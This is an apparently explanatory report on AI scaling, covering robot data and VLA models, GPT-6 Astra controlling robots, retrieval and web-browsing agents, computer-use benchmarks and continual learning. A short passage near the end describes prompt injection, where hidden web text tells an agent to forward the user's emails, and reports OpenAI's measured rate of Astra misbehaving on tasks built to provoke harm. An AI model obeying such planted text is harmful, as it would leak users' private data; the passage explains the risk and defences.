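Robot training data usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera footage and commands. Wu and colleagues trained versions of LingBot-VLA on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of such recordings from nine types of robot. Their success rate on 25 real-world tasks rose throughout this range, with no sign of levelling off.

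The final success rate was low, however. On a larger set of 100 tasks, with 130 demonstrations of each for the last stage of training, LingBot-VLA succeeded in 16.9% of attempts, compared with 13.0% for π0.5 trained on the same demonstrations. LingBot-VLA completed about 35% of the steps on average, so it often failed partway through a task. The curve was still rising, but it doesn't show how much data a reliable robot would need.

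The phone maker Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of data, most of it without robots. People carried handheld grippers fitted with cameras through homes, shops, factories and offices, and a vision-language model described what changed in each short clip. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports how the amount of this data affected performance on four household jobs, such as putting away shoes, in rooms the robot had not seen. All versions of the model had the same final training on robot data. The comparison covered only about 20,000 of the 100,000 hours because computing power was limited.

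| Handheld-gripper data | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

The success rate is flattening, since the last doubling added 6 points and the two before it added about 8 each. But the failure rate fell by roughly a fifth each time, as in a power law. If that continued, cutting failures from 25% to 4% would take nearly nine more doublings, or about 8 million hours, some 80 times what Xiaomi has collected. Three doublings are too few to support a forecast that long, but they show that a model can improve steadily and still be far from reliable.

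Model size mattered less than data in Xiaomi's tests. Models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of attempts, respectively, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* concludes that data may be the main bottleneck. Xiaomi's model had the best results of those compared on simulated benchmarks, including RoboDojo, a hard collection of 42 tasks, where its success rate was only 13.9%.

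First-person video of people working with their hands is even cheaper to collect. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed at about 350 hours and increased the human video from about 18 hours to 1,850. They described both human and robot hands by the positions of the wrist and fingertips, so that one network could learn from both. As the amount of video grew a hundredfold, the model's error in predicting a real robot's wrist position fell by 20%. The improvement was slow, but the error fell with every increase in video and showed no clear plateau.

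Predictions of finger position and wrist rotation did not consistently improve. The researchers suggest that software estimates hand positions from video too crudely to capture small movements, and that robot hands need different adjustments from human ones to keep hold of an object. In a simulated kitchen, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%. With 240 attempts at each level, chance could produce a difference of that size, although a second type of model improved by a similar amount.

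### What 96% success means in a factory

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that controls several kinds of robot. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the company tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car required. DeepMind called the test a pilot and reported a 96% success rate, which no outside party has checked.

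A 4% failure rate can be small or large, depending on what counts as an attempt. If it applies to each bracket, and a tray holds ten, only 66% of trays come out right (0.96¹⁰). If it applies to a whole tray, and the line needs one tray a minute, a tray fails about every 25 minutes, or 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Reducing that to one failure per shift would require a success rate of 99.8%. Mistakes also matter more when nobody notices them. A robot that stops and calls for help takes up a few minutes of a worker's time, while an unnoticed wrong part may hold up the assembly of a car. DeepMind says the robot corrected some errors itself.

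The tests behind the 96% here and LingBot-VLA's 17% are too different to show much about which model is better. Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of additional training had greatly improved performance before the robots went into the factory. A VLA can become fairly dependable at one job after special preparation, but AGI that includes physical work would require the same dependability across thousands of jobs, with little preparation for each.

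The amount of preparation seems to be falling. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) said that a smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, could adapt to a completely new type of robot with a few hours of data. For version 2.5, the company tested over 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that success rates rose by 30 to 100% over the previous version, depending on the task, and speed by 20 to 30%. These are relative gains, so a rise in success rate from 20% to 40% would count as 100%.

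### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots are about 100,000 years of data behind language models, measured by how long a person would need to read a language model's training text. At 250 words a minute, or about 20,000 tokens an hour, reading the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would take 750 million hours, or about 86,000 years without a break. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours amount to about 11 years.

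The comparison is crude because a VLA's backbone has already learned from text and pictures, so the VLA needs robot data mainly to learn movement. That is why ScaleVLA could learn tabletop tasks from five demonstrations. But text contains no motor commands, and nobody knows how many hours of robot data it would take to learn general physical skill.

One response is to extract movements from existing video, but a film of someone opening a jar doesn't include motor commands. In *RynnVLA-Latent*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to create a substitute, called a latent action. The network compares two nearby frames and compresses the change between them into a short list of numbers. It is trained so that the list helps predict what the second frame contains and how objects moved in three dimensions. A separate part of the list records the camera's motion, so that a turn of the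 head isn't mistaken for a movement of the hand.

Zhao and colleagues labelled 30,100 hours of data in this way, about 40% of it human video, 40% robot recordings and 20% simulation. A VLA with 4 billion parameters first learned to predict the latent actions, then learned from robot recordings how to turn them into real commands. It succeeded in 98.8% of attempts on LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark that Yu and colleagues also used. LIBERO no longer separates models well, since even a model with a 2-billion-parameter backbone scores around 91% with the full set of demonstrations. The result shows that the method works, so usable data is no longer limited to what people record with robots. It doesn't remove the limit that Yuan and colleagues found, where extra human video improved wrist movements but not finger movements.

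Simulation can produce any number of hours of training data, including the robot's commands. Infobae reports that DeepMind used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to build a detailed virtual copy of a scene filmed with real cameras and generate thousands of practice attempts in it. But a robot trained in simulation may learn the simulator's version of friction and contact, which can differ from the real world. LingBot-VLA succeeded in 88.6% of attempts on a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks, compared with 16.9% on 100 real-world tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the simulator, but high scores in simulation are a poor guide to performance on real robots.

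Another approach starts with a video generator instead of a vision-language model. A world-action model learns to predict the next frames of video and the robot's movements together, so ordinary video teaches it what usually happens when a hand pushes or lifts something. Yuan and colleagues compared one with a VLA on the same data. The world-action model did better when human video was scarce, while the VLA gained more as the amount grew. With all the video, their success rates in the simulated kitchen were close, at 45.4% and 43.8%. The researchers think predicting every pixel wastes some of a world-action model's learning on irrelevant details, such as the appearance of the hand. The world-action model also seemed to need a strong video generator. When they replaced the 14-billion-parameter generator with a different one of 5 billion, more human video no longer gave a clear benefit, whereas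 VLAs of 4 and 8 billion parameters benefited equally.

Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, so that robots become useful enough to sell and then collect data while they work. About 130,000 robots working 16 hours a day would record 750 million hours in a year. Much of this data would be repetitive, because a robot that sorts brackets all day records mostly that one task. Yuan and colleagues found that variety matters a great deal. When they trained on a single collection of human video, the error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as when they trained on a similar amount from several sources.

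### Touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, raised a different objection in September 2025. He argued that humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from video because skilled hands depend on touch, which video doesn't record. He wrote that researchers had spent decades learning to capture and process sound and images before neural networks succeeded with them, and that there is no comparable tradition for touch. If he is right, collecting more video will not make robots dexterous.

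The finger results in *EgoStudy* fit his prediction. The charger test is partial evidence against it, since ScaleVLA inserted the plug in 9 of 10 attempts using three cameras. Xiaomi's data also helped most with tasks that involve a lot of contact. On the shoe task, success rose from zero without the handheld-gripper data to 75% with 20,000 hours of it. Vision can evidently replace touch in some tasks where contact matters, though it may be slower. ScaleVLA took a median of 58 seconds to align and insert the plug, which a person can do in a few seconds, partly by feel.

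Brooks's argument is more about missing data than about the transformer. Pressure readings are numbers, so engineers can turn them into tokens or vectors as they do with joint positions. They also need sensors that survive daily use and enough recordings from them. The hands Google DeepMind now uses are mechanically capable, with 22 independent movements each, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims "human-level dexterity" for the system. According to Infobae, the system's training included a shared sense of touch for several types of robot, built from 5,000 hours of recorded handling. That is a twentieth of Xiaomi's collection, and the gains DeepMind announced are the combined result of touch and every other change to the model.

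## Can a general-purpose model control a robot without further training?

Xiaomi's and Google DeepMind's systems and ScaleVLA all learned from recorded movements. If the scaling argument is right, this training may become unnecessary, because a model that has learned how space and objects behave from text, pictures and code should be able to control a robot without it. In September and October 2026, several research groups tested this by connecting GPT-6 Astra to simulated and real robots without changing its weights.

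"Without further training" means only that the experimenters added no training of their own. OpenAI has not released Astra's training data, so outsiders can't rule out that the model had already learned from robot recordings or control programs.

### One cycle of control

Astra's output is text, so a harness has to turn it into movement. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, built a simple one called GPT-GEAR, which works in a loop:

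1. Observe: the harness sends Astra camera images, the position of each robot hand, and data on where the cameras are and how they see.
2. Choose: Astra estimates how far away the target is, then writes a command with a distance and direction, a rotation and a gripper setting.
3. Execute: conventional software moves the arm towards the requested position in steps of at most 1 centimetre and about 3 degrees. It rejects any step that the joints can't make.
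4. Inspect: the harness returns new images and the remaining distance to the requested position.
5. Correct: Astra compares the result with what it intended, looks up earlier images if it needs them, and writes the next command.

If Astra commands a 12-centimetre movement, the arm stops after 10 centimetres because the default limit is ten steps per command. The next command can cover the other 2. In simulation, Astra can also query the benchmark to find out whether the task is complete, but this check isn't available in a real kitchen.

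Astra's distance estimates were off by 2 to 4 centimetres on average in three examples. On four difficult tabletop tasks, it succeeded in 47.5% of attempts with images alone, 60% with images and the camera data, and 67.5% with images and an exact map of distances.

Astra could also use touch, which Brooks considers essential for skilled hands. On five simulated tasks, many of them involving insertion, it succeeded in 14% of attempts with cameras only. Adding pictures of the touch sensors' readings raised this to 30%, and adding the measured forces as text raised it to 50%.

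The model's success depends partly on the conventional software. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compared several kinds of command on RoboDojo, the hard simulated benchmark on which Xiaomi's model scored 13.9%. Astra succeeded in 15.6% of attempts when it specified where the hand should go and the software worked out the joint angles, but in only 9.7% when it had to set every joint angle itself.

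### Scores from 16% to 82% on the same benchmark

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested Astra on 12 benchmarks in its main experiment. Before the test, Astra studied the recorded demonstrations that developers normally use to train robot models. It wrote itself notes for each task, with instructions, example movements, reference pictures, short programs and ways to recover from mistakes. The notes then stayed fixed, and every attempt began in a fresh session. On most benchmarks, the researchers also allowed up to ten times the usual number of movement steps. With these notes and the extra steps, Astra succeeded in 81.9% of attempts on RoboDojo and 87.3% on DexJoCo, a benchmark for robot hands with fingers.

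Zhou and colleagues, who ran over 2,000 trials in all, reported only 26.92% on RoboDojo. They call this result zero-shot because they did no training for the benchmark, but Astra did have demonstrations in its input. They report no extension of the step limit, and this accounts for most of the difference:

| Demonstrations | Step limit | Success on RoboDojo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Usual | 15.6% | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, harness test |
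| Astra's own notes | Usual | 29.7% | Same harness test |
| Frames, text and movements | No extension reported | 26.9% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Astra's own notes | Up to ten times the usual | 81.9% | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, main experiment |

Demonstrations roughly doubled the success rate, and the extra steps roughly tripled it. The main experiment's score at the usual limit must therefore have been about 27%, almost the same as in the other study. The two groups used different harnesses, so this isn't a strict replication, but the agreement makes the lower figure more credible.

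Extra steps help because Astra often detects a failed grasp and tries another way. About three-quarters of the attempts unfinished at the usual step limit succeeded when allowed to continue. But in these simulations, a failed try carries no penalty and can't break the robot. The published scores of trained models come from the usual limit, so they should be compared with Astra's 27% at that limit. That is still higher than the 19.34% scored by the best trained model in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

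### Understanding the task and carrying it out

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* lists six remaining weaknesses:

- Astra's notes help much less on tasks unlike those in the demonstrations.
- Even simple tasks take too much time and computing for commercial use.
- Astra often can't verify that it has succeeded, or tell which condition is still unmet. It judged a mug to be hung because the handle overlapped the peg in a camera image, and the mug ended up on the table.
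- It often can't identify the cause of a failure.
- It can't reliably recover from serious mistakes, such as spilling the liquid it was supposed to pour.
- It loses progress during long tasks. After hanging up a pair of headphones, it went back to adjust one earcup and pulled them off the stand.

Zhou and colleagues sorted 164 tasks from five benchmarks by what each required. Astra succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks that tested understanding of instructions or rules, such as completing an equation with the right symbol. It succeeded in 36% of attempts at tasks that required precision and 33% at tasks that required a long series of actions. A task could belong to more than one group, and the groups differ in difficulty, so these figures don't measure separate abilities.

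The researchers then designed 36 scenes with simple goals but awkward geometry, such as moving a long bar through a narrow opening. Astra completed four of them without demonstrations and half of them with demonstrations. The researchers designed the scenes to target weaknesses they had already seen, so the scores don't show how often Astra would fail at ordinary work. The gain from demonstrations suggests that Astra often failed because it hadn't found a suitable movement, even though it could make one. This doesn't explain every failure, since Astra never managed to put a package in a drawer and close the drawer, even with demonstrations.

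Results on real robots were similarly uneven. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts without demonstrations and 20 of 25 after seeing one demonstration of a similar task. It placed a block in all five attempts without a demonstration, but failed all five times to pick up a mango that was too long for the gripper and lay beside a peach. With only five attempts per task, these success rates are imprecise.

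*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also tested Astra on eight real robots, including a humanoid, without demonstrations. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts, but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. ScaleVLA, which had trained on demonstrations of its task, plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts. The plugs and robots differed, but robot training still seems to help most with tasks that depend on precise contact.

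People still had to prepare some of these robots for Astra. One pair of robot hands failed all three grasping attempts, then succeeded in all three after a person wrote basic grasping movements for Astra to use.

Astra also used one arm's camera to guide the other arm. The camera on the arm holding a flower above a vase didn't show the opening, so Astra moved the other arm until its camera did, then inserted the flower. Recorded demonstrations rarely show this, because a person steering a robot usually watches the scene directly and has no reason to move a camera. Astra is therefore less likely to have been copying a demonstration, but its training data are undisclosed, so copying can't be ruled out.

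### Hours of thinking for seconds of movement

Most of the simulators paused while Astra computed its next command. RoboDojo's usual step limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports an average of 55 minutes of computation. Attempts with the extended limit averaged over three hours.

The most extreme figure comes from the robot company Galbot, in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). A simulated walking run of 30 seconds required 250 calls to the model, which took 39.86 seconds each on average:

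250 × 39.86 seconds = 9,965 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

Astra was therefore about 330 times too slow to walk in real time. To keep up while making the same number of calls, it would have to answer each one in 0.12 seconds. Even with the simulator paused, it did not reach the goal in any of five attempts at an obstacle course.

A robot can make fewer calls if a faster system handles the details. The Galbot team paired Astra with π0.5, the small vision-language-action model that had done nearly as well as ScaleVLA. π0.5 proposes the next 50 steps of movement. Astra either lets the robot carry out the first 1 to 15 or replaces the proposal with a correction of 1 to 5 steps. The cycle then repeats.

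On ten RoboDojo tasks, chosen mostly because π0.5 did poorly on them, Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, compared with 13 of 50 for Astra alone. π0.5 produced about 86% of the steps, so a few well-placed corrections from Astra made a large difference. The pair did much better than Astra alone at building a tower and folding clothes, but worse at sorting objects, where the main difficulty is knowing what goes where.

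Pairing Astra with π0.5 did not help on RoboLab, a set of simpler tasks for one arm. Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, the pair in 46, and π0.5 alone in only 18. The version of π0.5 used on RoboDojo had been trained on those tasks, while the version used on RoboLab had not. A fast controller is useful when it can already make roughly the right movements, so the better RoboDojo result depends partly on robot training.

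The pair was still expensive to run because Astra had to review the proposed movements. It used about 12.5 million tokens per RoboDojo attempt, compared with 22.6 million for Astra alone. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* uses a rule of thumb of $1 per million tokens, so an attempt would cost about $12 with the pair and $23 with Astra alone.

Delays can also make a correct decision wrong by the time it is carried out. In a simulated kitchen where time kept running, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds later, and by then the egg had charred. Long attempts also wear on real robots' hardware. Two flower-collecting runs ended because a robot's torso overheated. A robot in a home or factory therefore can't freely use the extra attempts that raised the RoboDojo score to 81.9%.

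### Reusing one successful attempt

Astra can work faster if it doesn't have to rediscover how to do a task. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a wheeled robot with two arms approach and press an elevator button in simulation. They varied the information it received beforehand and ran three trials under each condition:

| Information given to Astra | Average time |
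|---|---|
| Basic controls only | 1,025 seconds |
| Written summary of one successful attempt | 878 seconds |
| Summary and images | 851 seconds |
| Summary, images and matching record of commands and joint positions | 321 seconds |
| Robot geometry and camera data, without an earlier attempt | 437 seconds |
| Full record, robot geometry and camera data | 289 seconds |

The full record cut the average time by 68.6%. It helped because it linked what the robot saw to what it did, while words and pictures alone helped little. Astra reused the arm position that had worked before, then adjusted its approach using new images. All 30 trials in this part of the experiment succeeded, so the record did not change the success rate.

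The record also cut the time by roughly 60% when the robot started up to a metre from the original position. On a real robot in a different lobby, the simulated record halved the time. The real button was stiff and its light unreliable, so the researchers counted a trial as successful when the gripper touched the button. These trials show that the robot could find and reach the button, but don't show whether it could reliably press it.

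Each trial began in a fresh session, and the researchers gave Astra the record of this experience as files, so the improvement came from in-context learning, not continual learning. A robot that had to collect and choose its own records would face a harder problem.

### What carries over from general training

The results support the scaling argument more strongly than earlier robot models did. One set of weights controlled arms, wheeled robots and a humanoid, and could use force readings, new camera angles and a single demonstration. The ability to work out what a task requires and roughly where to move transferred better than control of fingers, rotation and contact. On a benchmark for a humanoid with dexterous hands, Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of 19% for Astra, while the best of the trained models in their comparison had reached 60.5%.

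These four studies don't show whether physical skill improves with scale, because Astra is the only general-purpose model they tested as a robot controller. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* cites early tests of several models, including one by the robotics company Pantograph. To measure a trend, researchers would need to test successive models with the same harness, demonstrations and time limits. They would also need to know how much robot data each model had trained on before crediting general training for an improvement.

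Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Galbot develops robots and the models that control them, and He and colleagues work for Huawei, which sells AI chips and models. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* has its homepage on the website of SenseNova, the AI model brand of the Chinese company SenseTime, and its harness tests build on SenseNova software. Zhou and colleagues come mostly from universities and had public funding. The company-linked studies report expensive failures as well as successes, but no outside group has yet repeated their main experiments under the same conditions.

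None of the studies shows that Astra could do a paid job. Showing this would require a timed test over many shifts that measures completed work, damage, computing costs and how often a person has to step in. In the real-robot trials in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, an operator stood by with an emergency stop, and a person judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

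## Can live internet access make up for fixed knowledge?

Astra pressed the elevator button faster because researchers gave it a record of an earlier success. It needs similar help with current events, because the developer freezes its parameters when training ends and later events don't change them. If asked who holds an office, the model will name whoever held it in its training text. Training a new model every time the world changes would cost far too much, so engineers supply current information when the model is used. They can fetch passages from a database, let the model search the web, or let it operate a computer.

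### Looking up passages

In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind connected a transformer, RETRO, to a database of nearly 2 trillion tokens. It works as follows:

1. A program cuts the database into passages of 64 tokens, and a small language model turns each passage into a vector.
2. The program cuts the text that RETRO is working on into chunks of the same length and turns these into vectors too.
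3. For each chunk, it finds the passages with the closest vectors, which takes about 10 milliseconds.
4. RETRO receives these passages, each with the 64 tokens that came next in the original document. Extra attention layers let it draw on them as it predicts the next chunk.

For example, if the text is about the opening of a bridge, the closest passage may come from an article on that bridge, and the tokens after that passage may give the opening date.

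RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, predicted most parts of a varied collection of test texts better than both Jurassic-1, with 178 billion, and DeepMind's own Gopher, with 280 billion. Adding the database helped about as much as making the network ten times larger, and it raised accuracy on a test of factual questions from 30.4% to 45.5%. But RETRO did no better on mathematics problems than an ordinary transformer of its size, which suggests that a database can more easily replace parameters that store facts than parameters used for reasoning.

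Some of RETRO's advantage came from copying. On one set of Wikipedia articles, the full database cut perplexity from 23.0 to 3.9, partly because it contained text that overlapped with the test. A fairer test used articles that people wrote or heavily edited months after DeepMind collected its data, and RETRO still did better at every model size.

Enlarging the database after training also improved predictions without changing the parameters. Borgeaud and colleagues suggested that updating the database might be enough to keep a model current, at a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining.

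### Searching in a loop

RETRO can't try another query if the passages it receives are useless. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) let GPT-3 do so by giving it a text-only browser. At each step, the model read a summary that included the question and part of the current page. It then wrote one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or saving a quotation. A separate program carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only record of earlier steps. After at most 100 actions, the model wrote an answer based on the quotations.

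GPT-3 learned the commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations. A second network, trained on people's preferences between answers, then picked the best of 64 attempts. Raters preferred these answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On questions designed around common misconceptions, 75% of the answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative, still below human performance.

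Today's research agents use much the same loop, with longer inputs and the ability to run code. The usual test is BrowseComp, which OpenAI launched in April 2025. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), its 1,266 questions are hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to check. The question writers confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve them. Steel.dev has compiled later scores, mostly from developers' own reports:

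| System | Reported | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 90.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | June 2026 | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |
| AREX-2 | September 2026 | 84.0% |

Scores for single agents have barely changed since April, so BrowseComp no longer separates the best models well. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, ran the test itself in August and measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching, which supports at least one of the companies' figures.

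AREX-2, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has 27 billion parameters. Its score was slightly higher than the one reported in April for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. As with RETRO, access to text let a small network match a much larger one, though AREX-2 could take up to 1,500 turns per question. The search engine also matters. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaced the web with a fixed set of documents to test search engines and models separately. Better search engines led to more correct answers with fewer searches.

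### Working through the screen

Much useful information sits behind logins, forms and menus, where a text search can't reach it. A model can get to it by operating a computer as a person would. The harness sends a screenshot, the model returns a click, a key press or some text to type, and the harness carries this out and sends a new screenshot. GPT-GEAR used the same cycle for robots.

A typical task on the first version of OSWorld, the standard test of this skill, takes a person two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of these tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) grades intermediate steps by dividing over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Common failures among the models included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the subgoal.

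*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts and tracing the order through email and bank records. A new email changes the task midway, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

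Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for the checkpoints an agent passes, while full completion requires all of them:

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Official test, June 2026 |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Reported by Simular, which helped create the test |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 72.6% | Only tasks that work offline |
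| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading |

The conditions differ too much to rank the results, but in every row with both figures, the full completion rate is far below the partial score. Epoch AI charts only full completion, which is closer to what an employer would care about, because an expense claim with one wrong number may earn most of the points and still be sent back. If checkpoints failed independently, an agent would have to pass each one about 97.5% of the time to finish half of the tasks that have 27 checkpoints.

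The agents in the June study rarely had trouble with the mouse or with writing code. They forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that progress depends less on larger models than on agents that can keep track of a whole task. This challenges the scaling argument, though the study didn't test a range of sizes within one model family.

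Some tasks, such as renaming a thousand files, are faster with a short program than with screen control. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) therefore also gives its agent a command line, which makes its scores hard to compare with those of agents that only use the screen. The test also replaces live services such as email and banking with copies, so that every agent faces the same conditions. Real websites change their layout and block automated visitors, so agents may do worse on them.

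### What access leaves out

An agent that can find a page still has to decide whether to believe it. BrowseComp barely tests this, because each of its questions has one short, settled answer. *OSWorld 2.0* includes tasks with contradictory records, which were among the agents' main weaknesses. WebGPT's raters rewarded answers that quoted trustworthy sources, but an answer that quotes its sources correctly can still be wrong if the sources are wrong.

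Web pages can also contain malicious instructions. A transformer receives the user's request and the page's text as tokens in the same input, so it may treat a sentence hidden on the page, such as one telling it to forward the user's emails, as part of its task. Developers train models to ignore such text and add software that checks risky actions, but neither measure is guaranteed to work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a related test, using computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful behaviour. Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. An extra automatic reviewer reduced Astra's rate to 1.8%. The figures are OpenAI's own and come from deliberately difficult tasks, so they don't show how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use.

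Internet access also doesn't change the model. WebGPT had the same parameters after answering a question as before, and the same is true of an agent that has just spent three hours learning to use a company's accounting software. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for memory storage for this reason, and treated web search as a workaround.

### Patel's objection

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks this is the main reason AGI isn't close. In June 2025 he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and co-writing essays. He rated them five out of ten on these tasks, which should have suited them well, and complained that they stayed at five. A human editor who starts at that level notices small things, learns what the audience likes and becomes extremely good within months, whereas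 the user of a model can only rewrite the instructions.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes better notes for the next one. No set of notes would be good enough, because much of the skill can't be written down.

Patel considers two possible ways around the problem. Reinforcement learning can improve a model at a given job, but someone has to build a practice environment for each part of the job, which his editors did not need. Models also improve within a session. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the model made good suggestions for the next ones. This understanding disappeared when the session ended, and summaries preserved only part of it. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model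 had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

From this Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He thinks solving the problem would have enormous effects, because copies of one model could do every job at once and pool what they learned. His argument is a practical one, while Rich Sutton makes a more general argument about learning from experience.

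Ryan Greenblatt replied that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples for each improvement, but that these are differences of degree and both are shrinking. He added that on many jobs models fail for other reasons first. In 2025 they couldn't match a programmer who had three hours for a task, so their inability to learn over six months hardly mattered. *OSWorld 2.0* partly supports him, since agents often failed within tasks of an hour or two, though losing track of constraints is also a failure of memory, on a smaller scale.

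### Why a network forgets

It might seem that a developer could simply keep training the model on each day's work. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. A network with two parameters is enough to show it. Suppose it computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, with both parameters at 1. Now it has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. Training on this example alone changes only w₁, because x₂ is zero, and w₁ rises to 3. The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 4.

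The network could fit both facts, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 get both right. Training on the new example didn't reach these weights because it didn't penalise mistakes on the old one. The usual remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. With a large language model, that means choosing a sample that protects thousands of skills and then testing whether it worked, neither of which a person has to do when learning a colleague's preferences.

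### Longer inputs and written notes

The simplest reply to Patel is that a model can be given more to read without changing its parameters. Suppose a worker reads, hears and writes 10,000 words an hour, for 160 hours a month. That is 1.6 million words, or about 2.1 million tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has a context window (the most it can take in at once) of 1 million tokens, which would hold about 75 hours of this work, or nearly two weeks.

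This calculation counts only words, which makes the gap look small. At 256 tokens per picture and one picture a second, what the worker sees in a month would add about 147 million tokens. Long inputs are also expensive to reread. At Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, reading the month's words once would cost about $21, though developers charge less for text the model has recently processed.

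Models have become much better at finding things in long inputs. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test that hides eight similar items in 512,000 to 1 million tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. But finding a remark from two weeks ago is easier for a model than using it to become a better editor. Keeping more text in the context window also doesn't always help. Kimi K3 scored 90.4% on BrowseComp when it kept everything in its window, and 91.2% when the harness condensed the history at 300,000 tokens.

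Written memory can hold more than any context window. At launch, OpenAI offered an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes as it moves from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows. This addresses the trouble Patel had with Claude Code, since the model can look up why it made a change even if its notes leave out the reason. OpenAI didn't report how much the feature helps.

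Notes are not always enough. In the robot tests, Astra's notes helped much less on tasks that differed from the demonstrations. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 69.0% on BrowseComp with a simple method of condensing its history and 78.6% when the harness discarded the history, so a poor summary can apparently be worse than none.

Both approaches leave the transformer unchanged, and they fit what the scaling argument predicts, because larger models have been better at in-context learning since GPT-3. Greenblatt considers it very plausible that continual learning will develop from this ability. The missing evidence is a test in which a model does one job for a month and improves as a new employee would.

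### Changing the weights

In his reply to Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo described a gradual route from *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario he co-wrote. In the scenario, developers retrain a model every week, and later every day, on data that includes its own recent work. The method is clumsy in early 2027 but more elegant by the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's own forecast in the reply was later than the scenario's. He gave even odds of such learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research. Frequent retraining would also keep the transformer, but it would have to avoid making the model forget what it had already learned.

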